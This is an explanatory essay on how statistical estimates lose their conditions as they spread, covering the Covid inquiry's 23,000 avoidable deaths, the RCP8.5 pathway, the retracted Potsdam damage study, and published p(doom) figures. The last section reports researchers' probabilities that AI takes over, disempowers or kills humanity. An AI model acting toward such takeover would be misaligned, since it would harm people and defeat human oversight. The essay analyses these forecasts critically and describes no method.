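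Part of the problem is that models usually treat behaviour as constant unless a policy changes it, as Hallett notes. Ferguson said that few models were built to predict voluntary changes because researchers did not understand them well enough. Modellers can project what would happen without those changes, but this doesn't answer the question a minister is likely to ask, which is how many people will die if she waits another week.

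### The inquiry's 23,000 avoidable deaths

The inquiry itself later omitted a condition. The executive summary of its November 2025 report said modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

The figure comes from Knock and colleagues, who estimated that an earlier lockdown could have reduced deaths by 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600. Their 95% interval for the lower toll ran from 15,900 to 38,400. With the actual toll held fixed, that interval implies about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths in the first wave. They added that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government also brought its autumn measures forward, so some of these deaths might only have been delayed.

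The inquiry's documents expressed progressively less uncertainty about the figure. The main report said that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented 23,000 deaths. Hallett said in a statement in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that "the evidence suggests" deaths would have fallen by that amount. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* used the words "modelling shows" and gave no interval.

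Journalists also reported the figure differently. The Irish Times' headline said that an earlier lockdown "may have saved" 23,000 lives, while RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) dropped the "may". In Island FM's *Covid-19 report goes a long way to answering inquiry's critics*, a commentator wrote that the government could well have prevented "at least 23,000 deaths", which turned a central estimate into a minimum.

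In February 2026, Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation sent the inquiry a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objecting that the word "established" overstated confidence in the figure and that the summary gave the wrong condition. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model started both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the mandatory lockdown of 23 March a week earlier, but the summary mentioned only the lockdown.

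The distinction matters because earlier voluntary measures and an earlier lockdown would have different lessons for the next pandemic. Hallett said that if the measures of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. The 23,000 figure includes the effect of a week of earlier voluntary measures, so it doesn't measure how many deaths an earlier lockdown alone would have prevented. The journalists could hardly have noticed this because, as the regulator acknowledged, Knock and colleagues had not spelled out in their paper that the scenario included earlier voluntary measures.

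Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was "too definitive" and said the inquiry had introduced stronger checks on its summaries. But he argued that the regulator's point about voluntary measures "does not change the position", because the finding that Britain should have locked down earlier rested on all the evidence and not on one model. This is a good defence of the finding, but it doesn't justify the number attached to it.

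Another model also suggests that acting earlier would have saved many lives. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* modelled both the voluntary and the mandatory measures starting a week earlier and estimated about 34,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 June. This is above the range implied by Knock's interval, even though it covers a month less. The two models' estimates differ by about 11,000 deaths for roughly the same scenario, which indicates how uncertain the exact figure is.

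*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports stronger objections from the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They argued that the inquiry had done what it accused ministers of doing, by presenting a "what if" scenario as fact. They were right about the executive summary but wrong, according to Johnston's account, to say that the modelling had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Knock and colleagues published it in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021.

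No later observation can settle the matter, because the date of England's first lockdown can't be changed. Unlike a projection about the future, whose condition might still come true, readers can judge a projection about an alternative past only by its model and inputs. They therefore especially need to know exactly what the model assumed.

### How a high-end climate pathway became "business as usual"

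RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and 8.5 is the extra heating from human activity in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5 assumes a large world population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Its successor, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same heating in a richer world that runs on fossil fuels. In SSP5-8.5, carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 are roughly 125 billion tonnes a year, about three times today's level.

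Both pathways are inputs to climate models, not forecasts. Modellers need figures for future emissions before they can calculate warming, and very different pathways let them see how the climate would respond to each. A high pathway is useful for this even if it is unlikely, because the effects of strong warming stand out clearly from natural variation in the weather. Modellers need more runs to tell low pathways apart.

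RCP8.5 was the only one of the four original pathways without any climate policy, so researchers who wanted to know what would happen without such policy tended to use it. Many called it "business as usual", which implied that the world was on that path. But a world without climate policy could follow many paths, and RCP8.5 was near the top of the range that researchers had published. In a 2020 *Nature* article, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that RCP8.5 "was intended to explore an unlikely high-risk future", as quoted in GB News' *Climate scientists admit doomsday scenario no longer believable*.

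RCP8.5 became a standard part of climate research. Most of the world's climate modelling groups ran its successor, SSP5-8.5, as one of four priority scenarios in a joint project. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, write that the simulations from this joint project were the backbone of the 2021 physical science report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* claims that the pathway also shaped numerous costly regulations. The institute campaigns against such regulations, so this claim needs to be checked for each one.

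The popularity of RCP8.5 is poor evidence that precision wins influence. The pathway was the top of a deliberately wide range, and its designers did not claim it was accurate. A better explanation for its spread is that it belonged to the official set of scenarios, was useful to modellers and was the only pathway without climate policy. Precision may have mattered more later, when researchers used RCP8.5 to calculate exact figures for damage and readers forgot which emissions the figures were based on.

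### The retirement of the pathway in 2026

Van Vuuren and colleagues published the next set of scenarios in April 2026, for use in the IPCC's seventh assessment. They wrote that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. Emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's level in the new High scenario, compared with three times today's level in SSP5-8.5.

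Even that scenario assumes that governments abandon their climate policies, international cooperation breaks down and renewable energy stops getting cheaper. Van Vuuren and colleagues say it is not "business as usual". They also warn readers not to treat their Medium scenario, which keeps policies as they were in 2025, as the most likely future, although it is now the scenario people are most likely to mistake for a forecast.

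They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood" but decline to give probabilities, because the judgments are subjective and researchers disagree about them. This avoids false precision, but nobody can score the word "plausible" for accuracy. Readers who want a probability will also supply their own, as many did when they called RCP8.5 business as usual.

*On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, recounts a post in which President Trump said a United Nations climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He confused the claim that emissions would follow RCP8.5, which its designers never made, with the claim that a certain amount of warming would result if they did. Van Vuuren and colleagues changed their view of how plausible those emissions are, but they did not find that climate models had overestimated the warming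 such emissions would cause.

Researchers disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible. Hausfather and Peters argue that cheaper renewables and climate policy made it less likely. If so, it resembles Report 9, whose worst case also became less likely partly because people acted. The political scientist Roger Pielke and the energy analyst Michael Liebreich argue that RCP8.5 was never plausible. In that case, retiring it corrects an old mistake and is little evidence that climate policy has worked.

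The disagreement is about what researchers could have known when they designed the pathway, around 2010. Emissions had grown fast in the previous decade as China burned more coal, so continued growth was easier to imagine than it is now. But RCP8.5 required coal use to keep rising for most of a century. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that even their new High scenario would use considerably more fossil fuel than the known reserves that companies could extract at today's prices, although less than estimates of everything in the ground. RCP8.5 required far more than the High scenario. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi were already questioning its plausibility in 2017.

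Both sides could be partly right, since the pathway may have been very unlikely from the start and become even less likely as solar and wind power got cheaper. Without a stated probability from 2010, we can't measure how much of the change came from new events and how much from a bad initial judgment. Neither position supports calling the pathway business as usual, since Hausfather and Peters rejected that label too.

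The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt gives a more ordinary reason for the change, which is that researchers periodically replace outdated scenarios. The previous set's projections began in 2015, but its climate simulations were not finished until about 2020, when the first five projected years had already passed. The new set starts from emissions data for 2023. The lowest scenarios also went out of date, because emissions did not fall as assumed. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* says that the lowest new scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5 °C throughout the century. Routine replacement explains why a new set appeared in 2026, but not why the top of the range came down so far.

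### Why high warming is still possible

Lower emissions do not rule out extreme warming, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues' central estimates of warming by 2100 range from about 1.5 °C to almost 3.5 °C across their scenarios. According to the World Climate Research Programme, warming could still exceed 4 °C under the new High scenario.

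A rough calculation shows how the two uncertainties combine. Future warming is approximately proportional to the total amount of carbon dioxide that people emit. The Competitive Enterprise Institute puts total emissions in the new High scenario about 40% below those in SSP5-8.5. Suppose the climate then responds 40% more strongly than expected:

**0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84**

Future warming would be only 16% below the central estimate for the old pathway, so the stronger response would cancel more than half of the improvement.

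Readers could easily miss this in the graph that accompanies the new scenarios. The shaded band around each temperature line runs from the 33rd to the 67th percentile, so it covers only about a third of the outcomes in the underlying simple climate model. Even if that model is perfectly calibrated and emissions follow the scenario exactly, the actual temperature has about a two-in-three chance of falling outside the band. Someone who reads the band as a 95% interval will greatly underestimate the chance of extreme warming.

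The simulations now under way should show a wider range of results, because most will specify emissions and let each model calculate how much carbon dioxide the oceans and land absorb. Earlier rounds left out that source of uncertainty because modellers usually specified how much carbon dioxide would be in the atmosphere. The scenarios also assume that climate change does not affect the economy, farming or energy use, so that other researchers can estimate those effects without counting them twice. An official planning flood defences for 2100 can stop using the emissions in RCP8.5 but would still need to allow for some of the temperatures projected under it.

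## One damage estimate in central bank scenarios: the retracted Potsdam study

Climate models turn emissions pathways such as RCP8.5 into projections of warming, but a central bank wants to know what the warming would cost. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published an estimate in *Nature*. Their paper, *The economic commitment of climate change*, put the loss of income by mid-century at 19%, with a likely range of 11% to 29%. Within seven months, the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had built their work into its scenarios.

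In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques of the study. One showed that bad data had changed its central estimate, and the other showed that its uncertainty range was too narrow. Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper that December.

### How past weather became a loss of 19%

Kotz and colleagues looked for the effects of past weather on economic growth in more than 1,600 regions over 40 years, according to PIK's *38 trillion dollars in damages each year* (2024). In simplified form, they assumed that

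**growth in a region = its normal growth + effects of this year's weather + effects of the past ten years' weather + an unexplained remainder**

Kotz and colleagues measured weather by average temperature, variation in temperature, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rainfall. They estimated the effects of these measures with a regression, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. They then applied those effects to the weather changes that climate models project.

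Including the ten earlier years can make the estimated damage much larger. Suppose a degree of warming cuts growth by half a percentage point in the year it happens. If growth then returns to normal, output ends up about 0.5% lower than it would have been. If growth is also half a point lower in each of the next ten years, output ends up about 5.5% lower.

The 19% is a loss compared with a world without further climate change. If income would otherwise have doubled from 100 to 200, a 19% loss leaves it at 162, still well above today's 100. The figure is an average of regional percentages weighted by population, so it isn't the share of world output lost. The estimated loss was 38 trillion dollars a year by 2050, with a likely range of 19 to 59 trillion. Climate researchers generally use "likely" for a probability of at least two thirds, so even a calibrated range could miss the true value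 about a third of the time.

PIK described the losses as "committed", meaning that past emissions will cause them whatever happens next, and said they were six times larger than the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C. Both could be true, but the comparison is a poor argument for cutting emissions, because cuts wouldn't prevent committed losses. Most of the benefit of cutting emissions would come after 2050. The study projected losses of about 60% in 2100 if emissions stayed high.

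### Why central banks needed a damage function

A damage function is a formula that converts climate conditions, such as a given amount of warming, into an economic loss. World Commerce Review's *Measuring economic losses caused by climate change* explains that risk analyses for the financial sector generally need one. To estimate how many of its borrowers would default in a hotter world, a bank has to assume a specific path for the economy, and a range such as "a loss of between 2% and 45%" doesn't give it one.

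*Understanding the economic losses from climate change*, by Aerts, Stracca and Trzcinska, gives that range across published damage functions for the end of the century under current climate policies. The officials Charles Manski described wanted single figures largely out of habit, but this calculation requires a single figure each time it is run. A bank could repeat the exercise with a mild function and a severe one, though this would take more work and make its results harder to compare with other banks'.

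Aerts and colleagues, who work at the European Central Bank, gave several reasons for choosing the Potsdam function. It was recent and used data from more years and regions than earlier work. It covered more kinds of weather, included delayed effects and gave losses for individual countries as well as the world. Its estimated losses were also towards the top of the published range, which suited scenarios meant to test banks against severe but plausible conditions.

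These reasons do not include a narrow interval. NGFS (2024) warned users that the projections came "with a wide confidence interval" and printed a graph of it. Its main results used the median. With the previous damage function, the NGFS had used the 95th percentile because it thought that function was likely to underestimate losses.

The new function raised the network's estimates of global losses in 2050 from 2–5%, depending on the scenario, to 7–15%. NGFS attributed most of the increase to the delayed effects of weather.

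Familiarity may have helped too. Wenz was also an author of the previous damage function, and PIK's *NGFS VI (CW)* describes the institute's work on the scenarios.

### Citations, adoption and decisions

The study also drew attention outside central banks. Roger Pielke cites a Carbon Brief count in which it was the second most covered climate paper in the media in 2024. By the time of its retraction, it had 168 citations and over 300,000 views (Retraction Watch, 2025). The Times of Central Asia wrote that US government agencies and the World Bank had used its projections in financial planning. The Daily Signal's *Turns Out Major Climate Study Peddled by Media Relied on Bunk Data* reports that the Congressional Budget Office cited it in December 2024.

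These facts show that the study was cited and adopted, but there is much less evidence that it changed decisions. Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, argues that the study could have affected almost everyone's finances, because bank regulators use the network's scenarios in stress tests. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan among those that used the scenarios. But the stress tests on that list relied on earlier editions of the scenarios, which had a different damage function.

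### What happened when Uzbekistan was left out

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang wrote the first critique. They repeated the analysis with one country removed from the data at a time. Removing Uzbekistan lowered the projected loss for 2100 from 62% to 23%, and the loss for 2050 from 19% to 6%, as The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast* reports. Removing any other country changed the results only slightly, according to the Daily Herald.

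In the study's data, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by nearly 90% in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90% in 2010. In World Bank figures, the country's growth ranged from −0.2% to 7.7%, according to the news agency Fergana. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) attributes the false collapse to a mismatch between two data sources. For 1995 to 1999, the researchers who compiled the data had converted United Nations figures at market exchange rates, when they should have used rates that adjust for local prices. From 2000, they used figures from Uzbekistan's statistics agency.

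One country out of roughly 80 could matter this much because regression minimizes the sum of squared errors. A growth figure that is 90 percentage points off adds 8,100 to that sum, as much as 900 figures that are each three points off. The same false collapse also appeared across all of Uzbekistan at once. The regression could reduce the sum considerably by attributing part of the collapse to the country's weather in 2000 and the ten years before. It then applied that estimated weather effect to the rest of the world.

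Removing one country took the estimate to 6%, below the original range's lower limit of 11%. Such a range accounts for chance variation in the data and for differences between climate models, but not for mistakes in copying or converting the figures.

### Why 1,600 regions held less information than they seemed to

The second critique came from a statistician at the same institute as the study's three authors. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, argued that the study had treated data from regions of the same country as independent evidence. Dividing a country into 20 regions produces 20 times as many growth figures, but if those figures were identical across regions, the extra ones would add no information.

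Schötz examined the regression's residuals, the variation it left unexplained. The average correlation between the residuals of two regions in the same country was 0.65. This makes sense, because a banking crisis or a change of government affects a whole country. Between consecutive years in the same region, the correlation was only 0.03. Kotz and colleagues had allowed for correlation between years, which hardly existed, and ignored the correlation between regions.

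Suppose someone wants to estimate a country's typical growth in a given year by averaging n regions, and any two regions have a correlation of ρ. The average is only as reliable as one from a smaller number of independent regions:

**effective number of regions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

For 20 regions with a correlation of 0.65, this gives 20 / 13.35, or about 1.5. The table shows the effect of calculating a 95% interval as if all 20 regions were independent. The last column assumes normally distributed errors.

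| Correlation between regions | Effective number of regions | Actual coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 55% |
| 0.65 | 1.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 1 | 34% |

If the correlation between regions is 0.65, the 95% interval misses the true value 59% of the time instead of 5%, or about 12 times as often as it should. Finer data would barely help, because even splitting the country into 200 regions would provide only as much information as about 1.5 independent regions.

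The example exaggerates the problem for the study, which estimated the effects of weather rather than simple averages. The amount of information lost in a regression also depends on how similar the regions' weather is. If one province has a hot year while its neighbour has a cool one, a recession that hits both does little to distort the comparison. But neighbouring regions often have similar weather as well as similar economic conditions.

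Schötz repeated the analysis using methods that allow for correlation within countries. The effects of average temperature, the study's most important variable, were no longer statistically significant. Losses under high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049 in the original study, but not before 2100 in the corrected version. Tests of how many past years to include now favoured short delays or none, and some favoured a model with no weather variables.

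An insignificant result means that the data are compatible with no effect. Because they contain so little independent information, they are also compatible with very large effects, so the result does not show that climate change is harmless. Schötz concluded that the study did not provide robust evidence for climate policy.

### The correction and the retraction

Kotz and colleagues posted a revised analysis in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth figures that combined two data sources and added a term for gradual changes in each economy's growth. They also widened the uncertainty intervals to allow for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The dollar figures below come from PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025), and the probabilities from *Nature*'s retraction notice.

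| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Income loss by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11% to 29% | 6% to 31% |
| Annual damages by mid-century | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damages compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C | 6 times | 5 times |
| Probability that damages differ by emissions path by 2050 | 99% | 90% |

The change in the last row is larger than it looks, because the probability that the two paths would not differ by 2050 rose from 1% to 10%.

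Bearpark and colleagues removed Uzbekistan from the original model, which cut the estimated mid-century loss to 6%. Kotz and colleagues corrected Uzbekistan's data but also changed the model, and their estimate fell only to 17%, so the two results don't conflict. PIK notes that each revision responded to a point the critics had raised, and that removing Uzbekistan from the revised model leaves the estimate inside its uncertainty range. That range now starts at 6%, so this is weak reassurance. It is unclear how much of the 17% depends on reasonable modelling choices that another team might have made differently.

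The new interval may still be too narrow. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the correction had not resolved his objection, because regions in the same economy resemble one another however far apart they are. PIK (2025) replied that the correlations between regions weaken with distance, and that the revised study also showed the results with a 1,000 km limit and with whole countries grouped together.

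Schötz's figures support his side of the argument. Within a country, the correlation was 0.65 for regions less than 1,000 km apart and 0.66 for regions further apart. Between countries, it was 0.17 for nearby regions and close to zero for distant ones. If borders are ignored, correlation therefore appears to fall with distance, simply because distant regions are usually in different countries. A limit of 500 km is reasonable for Switzerland, but it leaves out most pairs of regions in China or the United States, where the average correlations were 0.79 and 0.76.

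*Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the authors and the institute took full responsibility and said they would submit a new version for peer review.

The Potsdam researchers maintained that other research was consistent with their qualitative conclusions, which were that climate change does substantial economic harm, that the harm outweighs the cost of ambitious climate policy, and that it falls hardest on poor countries that contributed least to climate change. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* supports the first conclusion. The institute's own estimates, from different data, have the same sign and order of magnitude as the Potsdam study's. But 6% and 19% are arguably of the same order of magnitude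 too, so this agreement is little help to someone who needs a figure for a stress test.

The second conclusion is less secure than the first. If the dollar damages shrink in proportion, a 6% loss would cost about 11 trillion dollars a year, which is more than the policy costs of about 6 trillion but less than twice as much. A wider uncertainty interval around the damages could include the policy costs. The comparison would also still count losses that no climate policy can now prevent.

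### How the network responded

NGFS told users about the critiques in August 2025, in a notice on the scenarios' web page, and said that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". That fairly described the change from 19% to 17%, but not the fall of almost half in the lower limit. No one had yet peer-reviewed the revision.

On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to bear the retraction in mind when applying its scenarios, but did not withdraw them. It pointed out that results that didn't use the Potsdam loss estimates were unaffected, including its short-term scenarios and most of its estimates of the cost of moving to clean energy. It also said its scenarios "are not forecasts" but illustrations of plausible pathways.

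This defence works for the emissions in a scenario, just as it worked for Report 9's assumption that nobody would react to the epidemic. It doesn't extend to the damage function, which is an estimate of how much a given amount of warming would cost. Governments don't choose that relationship, and the estimate can be wrong even if emissions and temperatures follow the scenario exactly.

NGFS promised a new method for the next edition, due at the end of 2026, and said that an independent scientific committee would advise on it. Its July strategy, *From Principles to Practice* (2026), repeated the plan to improve estimates of physical damage and added that NGFS would strengthen the governance of its scenario work. NGFS may make deeper changes to its models in the edition after the 2026 one. By late October 2026, the new scenarios had not appeared among NGFS publications, so its latest edition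 still included the Potsdam losses.

Its estimates could also be too low. NGFS warned in 2024 that the estimates left out tipping points (thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system change abruptly), migration and other possible sources of loss. But they also left out long-term adaptation, which would reduce the damage.

### Bad data or a narrow range

The study probably owed its influence far more to its central figure than to its narrow range. PIK's press release put 38 trillion dollars and 19% in its headline and did not mention the range for the 19%. NGFS used the median. Allowing for correlation between regions widened the range but left the median unchanged, so NGFS's main loss figures would have been the same if Kotz and colleagues had published the wider range in 2024.

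The size of the losses, by contrast, was one of the reasons Aerts and colleagues gave for choosing the function. The loss projected for 2100 was about three times larger than similar earlier estimates. Bearpark and colleagues, quoted by Retraction Watch, found that without Uzbekistan's data it "aligns closely with previous literature". A study that agreed with earlier ones would have appealed less to newspapers and to a network looking for a severe scenario.

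The understated uncertainty may still have mattered indirectly. Kotz and colleagues chose their ten-year delays partly with statistical tests that treated regions as independent, and those delays account for most of the increase in the network's losses. Tests that allowed for correlation between regions might have led them to a simpler model with a lower central figure. The large number of regions also made the study seem to rest on more evidence than it did. Aerts and colleagues counted that number as an advantage, and PIK said the method reduced "the large uncertainties associated with long-term projections".

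The network kept using the function after the correction widened the interval in August 2025, just as the White House kept using IHME's forecasts after their intervals widened. This doesn't show how much the range mattered to the network, because it had no replacement ready and was not due to publish new long-term scenarios for another year.

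## Published p(doom) figures and how they spread

Most of the AI catastrophe probabilities in the news are subjective, meaning they express how strongly a person believes that a catastrophe will happen. People in the AI industry call such a number a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Critics could rerun the Potsdam study without Uzbekistan because its estimate came from data and a regression, but these probabilities don't come from a calculation they could repeat.

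*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people count only human extinction as doom. Others include the collapse of civilisation, or a future in which people survive but no longer control their society.

### One view, several figures

The period that p(doom) figures cover varies as much as the event they describe. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, one participant recalls that the philosopher Toby Ord's influential estimates covered the period up to 2100. Another thinks most current conversations are about the next ten years or less. A third says the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time in the future.

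One commenter in the same discussion would replace p(doom) with two numbers: the probability that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and the probability of doom if someone does. Another objects that a bare p(doom) doesn't specify what governments do about the risk, so people may treat it as something nobody can change.

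Suppose a researcher called Ruth holds these beliefs:

- There is an 8% chance that someone will build AI better than humans at almost everything by the end of 2030, and a 40% chance by the end of 2036.
- If someone builds it, there is an even chance that the developers will take serious precautions. With precautions, humanity has a 20% chance of permanently losing control soon afterwards. Without them, the chance is 30%. The average is 25%.
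- If humanity loses control, there is a 20% chance that everyone dies soon afterwards.

| What someone asks Ruth | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI kill everyone by 2036? | 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 | 2% |
| Will humanity lose control by 2030? | 0.08 × 0.25 | 2% |
| Will humanity lose control by 2036? | 0.40 × 0.25 | 10% |
| Will humanity lose control if someone builds such AI without serious precautions? | Stated directly | 30% |

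Ruth could honestly give 2%, 10% or 30% as her p(doom), depending on the question. If she said 2% and a colleague with identical beliefs answered a different question with 30%, a newspaper might report that the colleague was 15 times more worried. Two people can also give the same number and disagree. Ruth puts extinction by 2036 at 2%, so somebody who puts it at 10% thinks it is five times as likely as she does, although she might also say "10%" in answer to a different question.

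Ruth's answer would also depend on how much weight she gave other people's opinions. Her own arguments might lead her to 30%, but she might say 10% after considering that many well-informed people disagree with her.

On the podcast AXRP in 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he expected AI to reduce humanity's potential by 10% to 20%, averaged over all possible outcomes. When the host asked, he said this figure didn't assume that people had failed at alignment, which means making AI systems behave in accordance with human goals and values. If they failed as badly as possible, he expected a loss close to 100%. That is five to ten times his first figure, and neither figure is a probability of extinction.

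### What named people have said

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) gives the same range as Hinton's odds of "AI-driven catastrophe", which could include disasters that most people survive.

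Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave his figure at a conference covered in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, gave his in a social media post quoted in full in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). Christiano's most recent figure comes from a podcast interview transcribed in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Scribner reports the views of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs.

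| Speaker | Figure | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction, according to Axios | None reported | None reported |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | None reported |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | None |
| Christiano | More like 10% than 1% | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | Within the next year | None, but "significantly more" than 10% if developers race ahead |
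| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom", not defined | None reported | None reported |
| LeCun | Gives none, and says any guess is a wild one | "Doom", which he thinks much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | None reported | None reported |

Only Hubinger and Christiano specified both an event and a date. Both mentioned 10%, but Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years, and Christiano was talking about a takeover within one year, which people might survive.

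Yampolskiy's figure of 99.99% is the most exact. It leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding doom, a hundredth of the chance that an estimate of 99% leaves. It is also the hardest to interpret, because he doesn't specify the event or the date by which it would happen.

### Amodei's 25%

Axios explains p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". When asked about his, Amodei replied, "I really hate that term," and then said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", without mentioning extinction.

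TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* adds that Amodei saw a "75% chance that things go really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, so taken literally, "really, really badly" would have to include every outcome that isn't excellent, even a mediocre or mixed one. Amodei more likely meant to divide futures roughly into good and bad, which makes it even less safe to read the 25% as the probability of any particular disaster.

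Journalists supplied their own definitions of Amodei's 25% figure. TechRadar thought he meant threats to the systems that society depends on, existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes. Windows Central called it a 25% chance "of AI dooming us all". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and lists Amodei's as 10–25%. The question he was asked suggested this reading, but he rejected its wording and answered about a vaguer and probably much wider event, so his probability of extinction could be far below 25%.

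### Hubinger's post in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the posts with timestamps, which show that Hubinger replied less than an hour and a half later.

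Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Within days, journalists and bloggers had altered almost every part of the claim. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than" in its headline but left out the decade. Maxwell's headline kept the ten years but changed "more than 10%" to "10%". Her opening sentence added "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger hadn't stated. If he had meant it, his overall probability could have been lower than 10%, because companies might adopt safeguards.

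Hubinger said "more than 10%", which sets a lower limit but no upper one, so his words are compatible with both 11% and 60%. A headline of "10%" made his claim look more exact and less alarming than it was.

Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then shortens his timeline, describing his claim as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". She may have merged his "next decade", which runs to 2036, with Coxon's "end of the decade". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%.

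Some writers also attributed the estimate to the wrong person. In *The contagion of fear* (2026), the engineer Bryan Cantrill wrote that Coxon had claimed a probability above 10% and that Hubinger had agreed, but only Hubinger had given a number. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, gets the speaker and date wrong and omits "more than", although the summary beneath it reports Hubinger's estimate correctly.

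Some of these errors made the claim stronger and others made it weaker, so they don't suggest that the writers were all trying to exaggerate. But most of them made the claim shorter, since headlines have little room and qualifications are the easiest part to cut.

### "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk"

Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board when he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. Patel asked him how likely AI was to take over or disempower humanity in the next 6 to 12 months. Christiano said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year.

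This is a statement about orders of magnitude. Any probability above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1% when measured by ratio, and any probability above 5.5% is closer when measured by difference. Someone who thought the risk was 6% could have said the same thing as someone who thought it was 15%.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned Christiano's comparison into an approximate figure in the headline but quoted his exact words in the article. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) dropped the approximation and said he had "assigned a 10% chance" to a takeover within a year. Each version is only slightly more exact than the last, but a reader of the EconoTimes article would think Christiano had estimated the risk to within a few percentage points.

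He also told Patel that the risk would be "significantly more" than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. EconoTimes reports a further figure of nearly 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. If the risk at full speed is the same each year, 50% over three years is about 21% a year, which is consistent with what he told Patel. Headlines of "10%" and "50%" could therefore both describe Christiano's view, since the 10% covers one year and includes his uncertainty about precautions, while the 50% covers three years without precautions.

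In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises Christiano's estimate of the risk of losing control within a year from roughly 10% to "more than 10%", because he considers a significant slowdown unlikely. Suppose the annual risk is 21% at full speed and 2% if developers slow down. Christiano's overall figure would then imply about a 42% chance of full speed. Raising that chance to 90% would raise the overall risk to about 19%. Mowshowitz's adjustment is reasonable, but the result is as much his estimate as Christiano's. He quotes Christiano's original remark directly underneath, so readers can see the difference.

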